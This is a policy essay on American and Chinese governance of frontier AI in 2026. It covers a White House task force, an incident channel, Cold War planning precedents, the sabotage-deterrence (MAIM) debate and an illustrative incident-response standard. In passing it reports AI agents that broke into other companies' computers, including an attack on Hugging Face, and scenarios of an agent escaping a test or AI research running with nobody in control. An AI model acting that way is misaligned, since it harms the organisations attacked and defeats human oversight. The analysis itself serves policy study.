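On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and named Jay Clayton to lead it. Clayton, who had become director of national intelligence two months earlier, oversees America's spy agencies. He was previously a Wall Street lawyer, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and a federal prosecutor, and he has no background in the technology industry.

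Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leaders:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office

Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth and Bessent are members. Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of its four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which issued the June order and houses the government's testing institute.

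The White House has released few details, so most public information about the charter comes from the *Wall Street Journal*. The task force has 120 days to report, or until about 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. It is to study the risks to banks, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services, along with biological threats. The *Hindustan Times* says the report should also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation.

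The charter limits what the task force can recommend. The task force must plan for AI-enabled threats "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture", according to Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'*. (Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.) It must also recommend ways to improve the government's response "under existing authorities", which suggests it is not meant to propose new laws. A legal duty to report breaches might be an exception, because the government would probably need Congress to impose one on every company. Under existing authorities, the task force could still recommend clearer conditions for an order like the one in June.

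Democratic Representative Lori Trahan said the initiative lacked a lasting strategy with congressional backing, and her fellow Democrat Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. Their objection is partly fair, but a task force is a normal way to prepare a policy. A better test will be whether the task force, in its report, tells agencies or companies to do anything they weren't already doing.

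Clayton expects ways of governing AI to emerge through dialogue and has pointed to the methods the SEC and the Federal Reserve use to manage risk. In a television interview on 30 September, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he also compared AI with early aviation, when the government "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time".

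The history of aviation does little to support Clayton's case. When Congress decided in 1926 to encourage air travel, it also required the government to license pilots and certify aircraft, and airlines could not sign an accord instead. Promoting the industry also conflicted with keeping it safe, and in 1996, after a crash in Florida killed 110 people, Congress removed promotion from the regulator's duties. The SEC also relies on compulsory disclosure. All of Clayton's comparisons are with industries that the government regulates far more strictly than he has proposed regulating AI.

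### Being first or slowing down

Clayton's main argument for speed, he told the *Wall Street Journal*, is that "the risk of not being first is high". He said falling behind would increase both known and unknown risks, particularly from America's adversaries, and leading would make the risks easier to deal with. He has rejected a pause in developing more advanced models because other countries would carry on.

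Some of the people building those models wanted to go slower. Amodei, in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and eventually cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that Amodei was right, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

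Clayton's argument is strongest when the danger is a foreign attacker. A country with better models than its enemies can use them to find and repair flaws in its own banks and power stations before those enemies find them. AISI estimated that open Chinese models were four to seven months behind in cyber skills, which is roughly how long American defenders have to do this.

Clayton's argument applies much less to accidents at home. When an American company's agents break into other people's computers, having built them first doesn't protect the country, and the rush to do so may have left the developer less time to test them. The summer's incidents were all of this kind. A lead can help with such accidents only if the leader uses some of it to work on safety. Clayton says that leading will allow the United States to deal with the risks, but he hasn't said how much of its lead the country should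 be willing to use.

Trump made that question harder to avoid when he told AI executives in late September that America had "a very big lead". If he is right, the United States can lose a few months and still be ahead. If the lead is closer to the half-year that several measures suggest, a three-month pause would use up about half of it, and Clayton's caution is easier to understand. Officials who cite a large lead as proof that policy is working can't easily argue that the lead is too small to slow down.

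The developers' position has weaknesses too. They are asking for restraint while competing to release better models. The largest companies could also bear costly rules more easily than small ones, so the charter's warning about regulatory capture addresses a real risk. A company can slow down alone, as OpenAI briefly did, but it may lose customers and staff to rivals that don't. If the companies agreed to slow down together, they might break competition law, which Ferguson's commission helps enforce. They would probably want the government's approval first, and Clayton has shown no interest in giving it.

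The two sides are closer on how to inspect AI companies than on how fast AI should advance. Amodei's embedded evaluators and the accord's outside auditors would both let independent people look inside an AI company. Evaluators who work there every day should learn more than auditors who come once a year. The task force could recommend embedded evaluators without asking anyone to pause.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

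The first step in the American–Chinese talks was Biden and Xi Jinping's 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. It covered only one use of AI but showed that the two governments could agree on a limit despite the chip controls.

Trump and Xi agreed to further procedural steps in September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about incidents. The next day both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts saw no major breakthrough, but thought the working groups might help keep disputes from escalating.

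The two governments also disagreed about terminology. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, according to Reuters, and its own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

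Some observers compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A similar agreement on AI would need to list the incidents that require notice, such as an agent getting out of a test and attacking systems in the other country.

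The list would be hard to write, because a government that reports an accident also reveals what its models can do. Speed is another problem. OpenAI took a week to find out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Washington could not have warned Beijing about an attack it didn't know about. Anthropic has promised to report malicious activity, but Clayton's group still has to answer whether every American developer must report its accidents, and the channel can't work quickly until someone settles that.

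An agreed channel also helps in a crisis only if both governments are willing to talk. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In a future crisis, either government may decide that silence serves it better.

### Bessent's account and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November in New York, Bessent gave the fullest American description of the talks. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command of them. He also warned against illusions, since the two countries' interests would not always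 coincide.

The exchange on testing would be the most practical part. Evaluators in both countries have to work out whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and each could learn from the other's mistakes without handing over a model. But a good test for dangerous skills also shows developers what to train a model to do, so officials would have to choose carefully what to share.

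Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The meeting was friendly, but new American limits on renting chips had just annoyed Beijing. In Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, so both sides might prefer to start there.

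Xi urged coordination on safety and human control. Trump told the wider gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that AI had harmful elements needing careful management. These positions are partly compatible, because two countries can warn each other about accidents without accepting a global regulator. China's foreign ministry said Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence. Its account describes no specific safety mechanism agreed by the leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

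| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Position after Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Joint statement, November 2024 | Same | A political statement that neither side can verify |
| Incident channel | A direct way to report serious incidents | Confirmed in September | Agreed, with no public rules for its use |
| Regular dialogue | Next meeting due by November | Confirmed, under another name | No agreed results published |
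| Exchange of testing methods | Expected by Bessent | Not in the reported account of Shenzhen | An American hope |
| Human control of AI in general | "Human judgment firmly in command" | Xi says much the same | A shared aim without a method |
| Global rules | Trump opposes them | Xi wants shared rules and technical standards | Open disagreement |

On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, which suggests it wasn't yet in use. Trade talks had moved faster. The Board of Trade, which the leaders also discussed in September, held its first formal meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry said a working group on agriculture would follow soon. The AI agreement includes nothing like the access Americans had under Nunn–Lugar, when they could watch Russian missiles being cut up, so each government would have to take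 the other's word for what had happened.

### After the midterm elections

Republicans lost control of Congress in the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times. The new members take office in January 2027, a few weeks before Clayton's report is due. Democratic committee chairs can then demand documents and question officials about the June order, the accord and the incidents the companies disclosed. Passing a law will be harder because Trump can veto it. Bills that already had support from both parties, such as the one to give the testing institute a basis in law, probably have the best chance.

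The result also affects the defence budget. Most of the Pentagon's planned drone money for 2027 depended on a bill that Republicans could pass without Democratic votes, and they lose that option in January.

Trump has his own reasons to keep talking to Xi. Ng reports Chen's view that a farm deal would help the president after Republican losses in agricultural states. That gives him more reason to seek progress on soybeans than on AI incidents, which few voters are likely to notice unless one causes serious harm.

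The two leaders were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They had extended their trade truce only until 10 January 2027, so the chip rules and mineral controls were likely to compete with AI safety for their time.

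## What the cases share, and whether 1993 is a precedent for frontier AI

The table compares nine reassessments since 1991, all but one of them wholly or partly American.

| Case | What officials thought had changed | What they decided | Where the money went | What they dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Up Review, 1993 | The Soviet Union had gone; regional powers such as Iraq remained | A force able to win two regional wars at once | $91 billion in planned savings over five years; about $15 billion achieved | About a third of the 1990 force |
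| Weapons programmes after 1991 | Warheads might leak out of a weak Russia | Pay to dismantle them; keep American warheads without exploding any | Up to $400 million at first; about $1.65 billion a year by 2013 | Test explosions; for some years, a national missile shield |
| Turn to China and Russia, 2014–18 | America's technical lead was shrinking | Plan for one war against a great power | Mostly prototypes and existing production lines | The two-war standard; terrorism as the main concern |
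| AI commission, 2018–21 | The country was unprepared, and China was a peer in many areas | Advice only, with yearly spending targets | $52.7 billion for chips; far less than it wanted for AI research | No named weapon or programme |
| Chip controls, 2022–26 | A lead of two generations was too small | Licences for chips, tools and later rented computing | About $191 million a year for all export controls; about $52 billion in chip subsidies | Tolerance of Chinese progress; later, the near-ban on chips such as the H200 |
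| Testing institutes, 2023–26 | Private models might have dangerous capabilities | Voluntary tests by small public bodies | $10–15 million a year in America; about £66 million in Britain | Bias and fairness; in America, any mention of loss of control |
| American defence strategy, 2026 | The homeland came first; adopting AI slowly was the greater risk | Seven AI projects with monthly reports | $13.4 billion requested for autonomy, mostly vehicles | Half the staff of the weapons-testing office; Anthropic as a supplier |
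| China's plans, 2017–30 | Other countries had made AI a national strategy; later, rivalry had grown | Industry targets, then "AI+" and self-reliance in chips | No reliable total; mostly data centres and chips | Little stated, apart from unplanned local data centres |
| Washington's response and talks with Beijing, 2026 | Models could do serious harm through misuse or accident | An accord, a task force and an incident channel | No large sum announced | Nothing named |

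### Patterns and exceptions

The last column has the least in it. Officials said openly what they were giving up in 1993, when money was short, and in the nuclear testing case, where giving something up was part of the aim. In the AI cases, they named very little besides bias and fairness. A growing budget makes it easy to leave losses unnamed, because one office can gain a priority without anyone telling another office that it has lost one. The turn to China and Russia is an exception, since Jim Mattis openly gave up the two-war standard in 2018 while the defence budget was rising fast.

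Governments also spend far less on checking whether things work than on building them. The American testing institute and the Pentagon's weapons-testing office are the clearest examples. But in the mid-1990s the Clinton administration planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year to make sure old warheads would still work, at least 300 times what the institute gets now. Some of that gap is to be expected, because giant lasers cost more than software evaluators, but ownership probably matters more. The government owned the warheads and would have had to answer for a failure.

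Most of these reassessments were forced by an event. Chorev and Predd (2025) make the same point about foreign policy in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, citing the attacks of September 2001, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, each of which upset a president's plans. Herman, a historian at the Hudson Institute, traces China's 2017 plan to the defeat of the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie by the computer program AlphaGo, less than two months before the plan appeared. Officials must have been drafting the plan before the match, so the defeat probably helped its reception more than it shaped its content.

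The AI commission and the testing institutes are different because governments set them up before AI had caused any disaster. In Washington, both got much less money than their supporters wanted. In all nine cases, a government changed course, so the cases can't show how often governments notice a shift in power and do nothing.

### The case for copying 1993

The best argument for 1993 as a precedent is that Les Aspin looked at forces, weapons, bases and industry together and published the result. He began by asking the Pentagon to reassess "all of our defense concepts, plans, and programs from the ground up", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, but he didn't manage that.

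No government has conducted a single review of this kind for frontier AI. In Washington, the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the new task force each handle part of the subject, and their policies can conflict even if each does its own job sensibly. A single review would at least have required officials to explain why China may apply to buy H200 chips but faces new limits on renting them.

Aspin also set a standard that other people could check. Because he promised to win two wars and listed the forces for doing so, Ike Skelton could calculate that they were not enough and announce it. Critics cannot make the same kind of calculation for a goal of "as large of a lead as possible" or an order to adopt AI faster.

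Congress helped by producing alternatives with cost estimates, including Aspin's own. On AI, members of Congress have mostly proposed individual policies, such as a bill for the testing institute. Broader alternatives tend to come from outside government. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) set out six archetypal strategies and look for "no-regret" steps that could start a national strategy before anyone chooses one of the six.

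Finally, the 1993 review led to regular ones, even if the later ones grew dull. AI strategy has not had the protection of regular reviews. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, introduced Biden's memorandum as America's "first-ever strategy" for using AI and managing its risks. Trump rescinded the memorandum less than twenty months later. A new president is entitled to do that, but a law requiring regular reviews would make the president explain what had changed.

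### What was different in 1993

Aspin was cutting a military whose main enemy had disappeared. The Pentagon spent the rest of the decade with forces too small for its stated strategy, and no great power took advantage. A government that makes a similar mistake about AI has less room for error, because its competitor is about half a year behind.

Shrinking budgets made the review more honest by forcing people to choose. When the Pentagon asks for 42 per cent more money in a year, as it did for 2027, it has less reason to decide what it can do without. But evaluators who understand frontier models are still hard to hire, so an AI review could usefully start with how they should spend their time.

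Aspin could also give the Army orders, so when he settled on ten active divisions, it had to cut down to ten. Companies own frontier AI, so the government has to buy it, license parts of it, test it with their agreement or, as in June 2026, turn to a law written for another purpose.

AI models are much harder to measure than military forces, because what a model can do depends on its safeguards and on how many copies are running. Even for a division, which has a known number of soldiers and tanks, Aspin had to invent the "Desert Storm Equivalent" to guess at quality. Officials can count chips, data centres, trained evaluators and the hours it takes to trace an incident, and a standard based on those would be better than one based on a score for the models.

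The timetable is the part of the 1993 precedent that fits frontier AI worst. Aspin's review took about seven months. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as the figures Faisal reported suggest, it grows almost fourfold in seven months and about tenfold in a year. A review every four years would be too infrequent to set limits on particular models, but it could still settle questions that change more slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a model.

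The 1993 procedure is therefore worth copying on a faster timetable, but the review is little help in deciding how much to spend or which danger to put first. Aspin's planners assumed that a force built for two big wars could handle everything smaller, and Larson and colleagues found that it couldn't. A government that designs its AI policy around China may make the same mistake by assuming that the policy will also handle accidents at home.

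### NSC-68

The United States has also reassessed its priorities while a rival was getting stronger. In the second half of 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and Mao Zedong's communists took power in China. On 31 January 1950, President Truman ordered a review of national security policy. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the review, and his report, NSC-68, circulated within the government in April.

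The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* describes a document written to persuade. Nitze's group considered four strategies. They rejected isolation, war and carrying on as before, and recommended a rapid build-up of political, economic and military strength. They warned that on existing plans the Soviet Union might be able to bring about a disaster by 1954. Nitze kept the aim of containment, the policy of stopping Soviet expansion by means short of war, but he wanted far more weapons to support it than George Kennan, who devised the policy, had wanted. NSC-68 gave no total cost.

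Truman had hoped to hold defence spending down. He asked what the plan in NSC-68 would cost, and it might have gone no further if North Korea had not invaded South Korea on 25 June. He signed NSC-68 in September and approved a four-year programme in December.

Truman had proposed $13 billion for defence in fiscal year 1951. The government paid out about $24 billion that year, $46 billion the next and $53 billion in 1953, about four times the original proposal. The Council on Foreign Relations says the country spent $58 billion in fiscal 1951, and the editors' introduction to one edition of the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950) gives more than $60 billion, but these seem to be sums that Truman requested or Congress approved.

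Nitze did not greatly exaggerate the threat from Soviet weapons. His group expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, and later estimates put the number nearer 150. His account of Soviet intentions is harder to defend. NSC-68 described a "slave state" with an "implacable purpose", but Charles Bohlen, one of the State Department's best Soviet experts, thought Soviet leaders cared most about staying in power. Stalin did approve the invasion of South Korea, but only after turning down earlier requests, which suggests he was a cautious opportunist.

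Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, more or less conceded the charge in his memoirs. He wrote that the report was meant to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" into action, and that its points were "clearer than truth".

NSC-68 still has admirers. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Vision for Competitiveness* (2023), a technology strategy from the organisation Eric Schmidt founded, says NSC-68 inspired its purpose, clarity and structure. The Vandenberg Coalition (2026), a group of hawkish foreign policy experts, draws the lesson from NSC-68 that budgets have to match the language of a strategy. That is good advice, but NSC-68 is an odd example of it, because Nitze's group left out the cost and it took the Korean War to secure the money.

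NSC-68 has a more basic flaw as a model for AI policy. Officials wrote it to win an argument, and a threat assessment written for that purpose is hard to use afterwards to judge the size of the threat. China's published plans are weak evidence that it is racing to build general AI. People who rely on them to say that it is may be repeating Nitze's mistake about intentions, even if they are right about China's abilities.

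### Solarium

President Eisenhower inherited Truman's build-up in 1953 and thought it too expensive to sustain for decades. His treasury secretary, George Humphrey, argued that to face the Soviet threat over a long time "we must spend less than we now are spending", as the National Park Service quotes him. That May, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, met in the White House sunroom and planned Project Solarium, an exercise to compare strategies.

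According to Hudson's *Solarium at 70* (2023), three teams spent six weeks in the basement of the National War College, each developing the strategy it was given. Kennan's team took containment. Major General James McCormack's team proposed drawing a line and threatening a major military response if the Soviet Union crossed it. Vice Admiral Richard Connolly's team looked for ways to "roll back" communist gains, including covert action. All three presented their work to Eisenhower on 16 July. According to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs*, staff then wrote summaries for a meeting on 30 July, and representatives of the teams had to agree to them first. This requirement stopped anyone from weakening a rival option in the summaries.

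In October the administration adopted NSC 162/2, the basis of the New Look. The strategy relied on nuclear weapons because they were cheaper than large armies, and aimed to contain communism without trying to overthrow existing communist governments. Defence spending fell from about $53 billion in fiscal year 1953 to $43 billion in 1955, though much of that drop came from the end of the fighting in Korea. Meanwhile, the nuclear arsenal grew from about 1,000 weapons in 1953 to more than 18,000 by 1961. Eisenhower made his strategy affordable by buying far more of the most destructive technology available, which should worry anyone who hopes AI will let the Pentagon achieve more with fewer resources.

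The Blavatnik School of Government's *Project Solarium* (2025) recommends the exercise as a method that forces governments to make trade-offs. It looks better than Nitze's method because every strategy had able people working to make it succeed. But the choice may have been less stark than admirers suggest. Charles Murphy, the journalist who first revealed the exercise in *Fortune* in 1956, concluded that Eisenhower had combined the first two options. None of the teams considered a real compromise with Moscow.

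Hudson adds that Solarium had no official successor. Eisenhower's administration never wrote the method down or used it again. The documents stayed secret for over thirty years, and historians built up Solarium's reputation after the government released them in the mid-1980s.

For a period of rivalry, Solarium is still the more useful precedent. An AI version could assign one team to argue for racing ahead, another for slowing down jointly with China, and a third for preparing to absorb the damage. The government would need to publish more than Eisenhower did, because private developers would need to read the strategy to follow it.

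### The Manhattan Project

Many people, including Trump and Sullivan, prefer to invoke the Manhattan Project. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the president, called for "moonshot" programmes modelled on it. The comparison appeals because the American government brought scientists, money and factories under one general from 1942 and had an atomic bomb in less than three years.

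Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) objects that AI has no clear endpoint of that kind. A bomb either explodes or doesn't, but a country benefits from AI by using it in schools, factories and armed forces over many years. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* similarly argues that the idea of a decisive race with Beijing misreads the competition. These criticisms are strong against a general programme to "win" at AI, but weaker against one with a narrower aim, such as building a single system that can do AI research by itself.

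Ownership is a bigger obstacle. In 1942 no company was selling atomic bombs, so the government had no domestic competitors. For a similar AI project, it would have to take over or duplicate the work of companies that expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. Even the Manhattan Project, with all its secrecy, gave America a monopoly for only four years. The Soviet Union, helped by its spies, tested its bomb in 1949, much sooner than Washington had thought possible.

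### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject the Manhattan Project model for another reason. They think rivals would not wait for it to succeed. Schmidt co-wrote the paper two months after the organisation he founded had recommended the opposite. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, which is much more definite than the Trump administration's official use of the term.

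Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to control superintelligence alone, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that prospect should deter states from trying. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) sets out the reasoning in steps.

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone else, and might be able to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces.
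2. Its rivals couldn't rely on promises that it wouldn't.
3. The likeliest route is what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. This could also end with nobody in control.
4. Other states could interfere. Data centres are huge, give off a lot of heat and are hard to bury, and most AI companies have weak security.

They argue that sabotage is therefore likely whether or not anyone approves of it, so governments should make it predictable. They recommend that governments agree on steps of escalation, discuss red lines, use inspections, and avoid dramatic efforts to protect AI projects from attack.

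Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, reply that the threat may not deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their point that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that winning is worth *W* more than stopping, that sabotage works with probability *p*, and that being sabotaged is worse than stopping by *D*. Racing is a bad bet only if

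(1 − *p*)*W* ≤ *pD*, which simplifies to *p* ≥ *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If sabotage would leave a state no worse off than stopping, *D* is zero, and only sabotage that is certain to succeed will deter it. If the prize is worth ten times the extra damage, its rivals' sabotage needs a 91 per cent chance of success. A lower chance is enough if they threaten more damage, but that means moving from computer viruses towards missiles.

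Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Protecting a project against attack takes money and time, so the threat of attack slows the project down, and a state that ignores repeated warnings reveals its intentions. This is reasonable, but it describes a way to delay superintelligence, which is much less than the stability their name for the policy suggests.

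The critics also doubt that governments could detect what they were supposed to deter. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that detecting it reliably is harder than the MAIM proposal suggests. OpenAI needed a week to trace an attack to its own agents, so a foreign spy agency could well miss the moment when AI research stops needing people, or wrongly conclude that it had come. Inspections would help, but Americans could inspect Russian missile sites only while Russia allowed it.

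In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney compare MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence and doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage when America and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a short lead into a huge one. David Abecassis, another critic, says this might happen within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. Much of the proposal depends on these guesses about speed. If progress is slow, no state gets close enough to domination to justify an attack, and if it is very fast, the attack comes too late.

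*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favorable to deterrence, which it counts among the promising alternatives to a race because it would slow both sides. The main risk it identifies is that if AI projects become well protected against hackers, physical attack would be the only threat left, and a cyber dispute could become a war. Even a policy of threatening sabotage would probably increase hostility, which makes developers take more risks in the simple model of an AI race.

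Two of the RAND critics have since proposed gentler ideas. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, wants to replace threats with mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-assisted weapons, rather than try to win the race or restrict it, so that it can avoid disaster whatever happens. Resilience has an advantage over MAIM because a country can improve it alone and without knowing exactly what its rivals are doing. But someone would still have to write a planning standard before officials could judge how much resilience or "rideout" capacity is enough.

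### An invented planning standard for AI

The following standard is an illustration. No government has adopted it, and its numbers are made up to show how one would work.

*The federal government must be able to contain two serious AI incidents that begin in the same week, one a foreign attack and the other an accident at an American company.*

An incident is serious if an AI system disrupts an essential service or breaks into a company that many others depend on. To contain it, officials must identify the system responsible within 24 hours, stop it within 72, and restore essential services within a week. Listing accidents as a separate category keeps planners from treating them as smaller versions of a Chinese attack.

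As in 1993, planners would begin with a building block for one incident. Suppose they decide on 12 posts:

- four people tracing the system's actions through computer records
- three testing the model to find out what else it can do
- two working with the organisations under attack
- one lawyer
- one contact for the developer and one for foreign governments

Keeping a post filled day and night takes about five people, allowing for leave and illness. Filling the 12 posts needed for one incident therefore takes 60 people, and handling two incidents at once takes 120. At $300,000 each, including overheads, 120 people would cost $36 million a year. That is two to four times the American testing institute's whole budget and less than 0.3 per cent of the Pentagon's 2026 budget request for autonomy.

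Officials would also need the legal power to make developers keep detailed records of what their systems do and report incidents within hours. Someone in government would need clear authority to suspend a model. The July attack on Hugging Face would have failed the 24-hour test by about a week. More investigators in Washington would hardly have helped, because the evidence was at OpenAI.

The standard would need regular tests too. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes crisis games that RAND already runs, in which a mock national security adviser leads participants through an AI emergency. An unannounced version with real officials could measure how many hours they take. Planners should also write down in advance which results would make them change the standard, as RAND advised the Pentagon to do in 2001. A sensible criterion would be missing the 24-hour limit in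 two consecutive exercises. The Super Intelligence Force could include tests and criteria like these in its 120-day report.

It would fail in several ways. Most immediately, nobody may know at first which incident is the attack and which is the accident. Two teams might even turn out to have been investigating the same event.

Whether it is enough to plan for two emergencies at once also depends on how often they happen. If serious incidents happened independently and each took a month to clear up, six a year would mean that three or more were under way at once about 1.4 per cent of the time. With 24 a year, the figure would be 32 per cent. Both figures come from the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for independent events. Real incidents might not be independent, because many organisations use the same few models and a single flaw could affect them all. RAND has considered futures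 in which AI incidents spread through infrastructure, supply chains and labour markets. A standard that counts separate emergencies would make little sense in those conditions.

An AI version of the two-war standard would also lack most of the deterrent effect that Aspin expected from the original, because a well-staffed response team might deter a foreign government but can't deter accidents.

Aspin's planners counted the same scarce bombers twice. Budget officials would be tempted to do the same with three model testers, arguing that two incidents in one week were unlikely.

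Some harms can't be contained. If a model helps someone make and release a dangerous virus, stopping the model within 72 hours achieves very little. The government has to find that ability before the model is released, but an administration that had just met its two-incident target might decide it needs fewer people to look for it.
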